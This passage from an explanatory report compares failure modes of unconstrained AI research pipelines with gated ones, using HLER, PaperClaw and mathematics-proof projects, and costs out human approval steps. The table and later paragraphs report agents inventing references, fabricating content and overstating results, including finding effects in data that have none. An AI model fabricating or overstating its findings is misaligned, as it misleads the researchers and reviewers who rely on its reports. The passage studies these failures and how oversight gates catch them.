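The same objection applies to the 280-run experiment. Constraints that help a weak model may also limit a better one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that early scaffolds, the custom code and instructions around a model, often did not transfer well to later models.

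This is a good reason not to put much effort into elaborate role descriptions or step-by-step prompts. It applies less to fixed estimation code, which gives the same output whichever model calls it. Strong models can also still need structure, since the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem made little lasting progress until they had a better platform.

The 72 failures in the unconstrained version of HLER give a rough idea of what better models could change:

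| Main failure | Runs | What a better model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or other fabricated content | 21 | Avoid most of it |
| Text that misstates or goes beyond the results | 18 | Make fewer mistakes, but it may still favour a strong story |
| A question the data cannot answer | 17 | Avoid most of them by inspecting the data |
| A design that cannot support a causal claim | 15 | Recognise more of them, but not supply the missing evidence |
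| Errors in data handling or code | 1 | Avoid most of them |

If a future model eliminated fabrication, infeasible questions and coding errors, the unconstrained version would have 39 fewer failures, leaving 33, about twice HLER's 16. If the model also stopped misstating results, 15 would remain, about as many as HLER had with the older model. Both totals are probably too low, because the reviewers recorded only the main failure in each run, and fixing it could expose another. HLER would presumably improve with a better model too.

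Overstatement may be slow to disappear because it depends on the agent's goal. Even late-2026 models usually found something compelling in data with no effects when asked to, and more skill would let them search faster. Changing the request or fixing the test in advance addresses the cause more directly than using a stronger model.

When a causal design is weak because evidence is missing, a better model can at most decline to make the causal claim. That helps only if the pipeline lets a run end without a paper, which the unconstrained version of HLER did not allow.

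Laboratory experiments can supply the missing evidence. Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist system suggested three existing drugs for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. In tests on live human liver cells, two of them blocked the scarring, while two drugs chosen by an experienced researcher showed no benefit. An experiment was needed to show that the agents' suggestions were better. The article argues that AI has made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive in most sciences.

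### What gates cost

An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and stops for three human decisions. If a researcher spent ten minutes on each, the decisions would take 30 minutes, longer than the run. At an assumed $60 an hour, that time would cost $30, at least 20 times the model fees. The particle-physics pipeline needs one approval for about ten hours of work, so one person could supervise many more analyses.

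In mathematics, requiring human approval of every step would have made the projects impractical. At five minutes each, checking the 29,500 theorems behind the Fermat proof would take about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand into a form a computer can check, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The agents took 17 hours. OpenAI put the cost of solving the Navier-Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

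Gates may also add little when a run is already going well. PaperClaw's guided and autonomous papers, for example, scored about the same.

If the work has no automatic test, someone still has to check the results of a pipeline without gates. Only 28 of the 100 unconstrained runs in the HLER experiment produced a sound paper, and finding those 28 would require examining all 100. At an hour per paper, that is more than three and a half hours for each sound one. With a gate at the start, a person can reject an infeasible question in minutes, before the pipeline writes a draft.

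If the pipeline's owner skips this work, reviewers at journals and conferences have to do it. Zhu and Wu report that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026. AI-written papers account for only part of that increase, but each one takes up reviewers' time whether or not its owner has read it.
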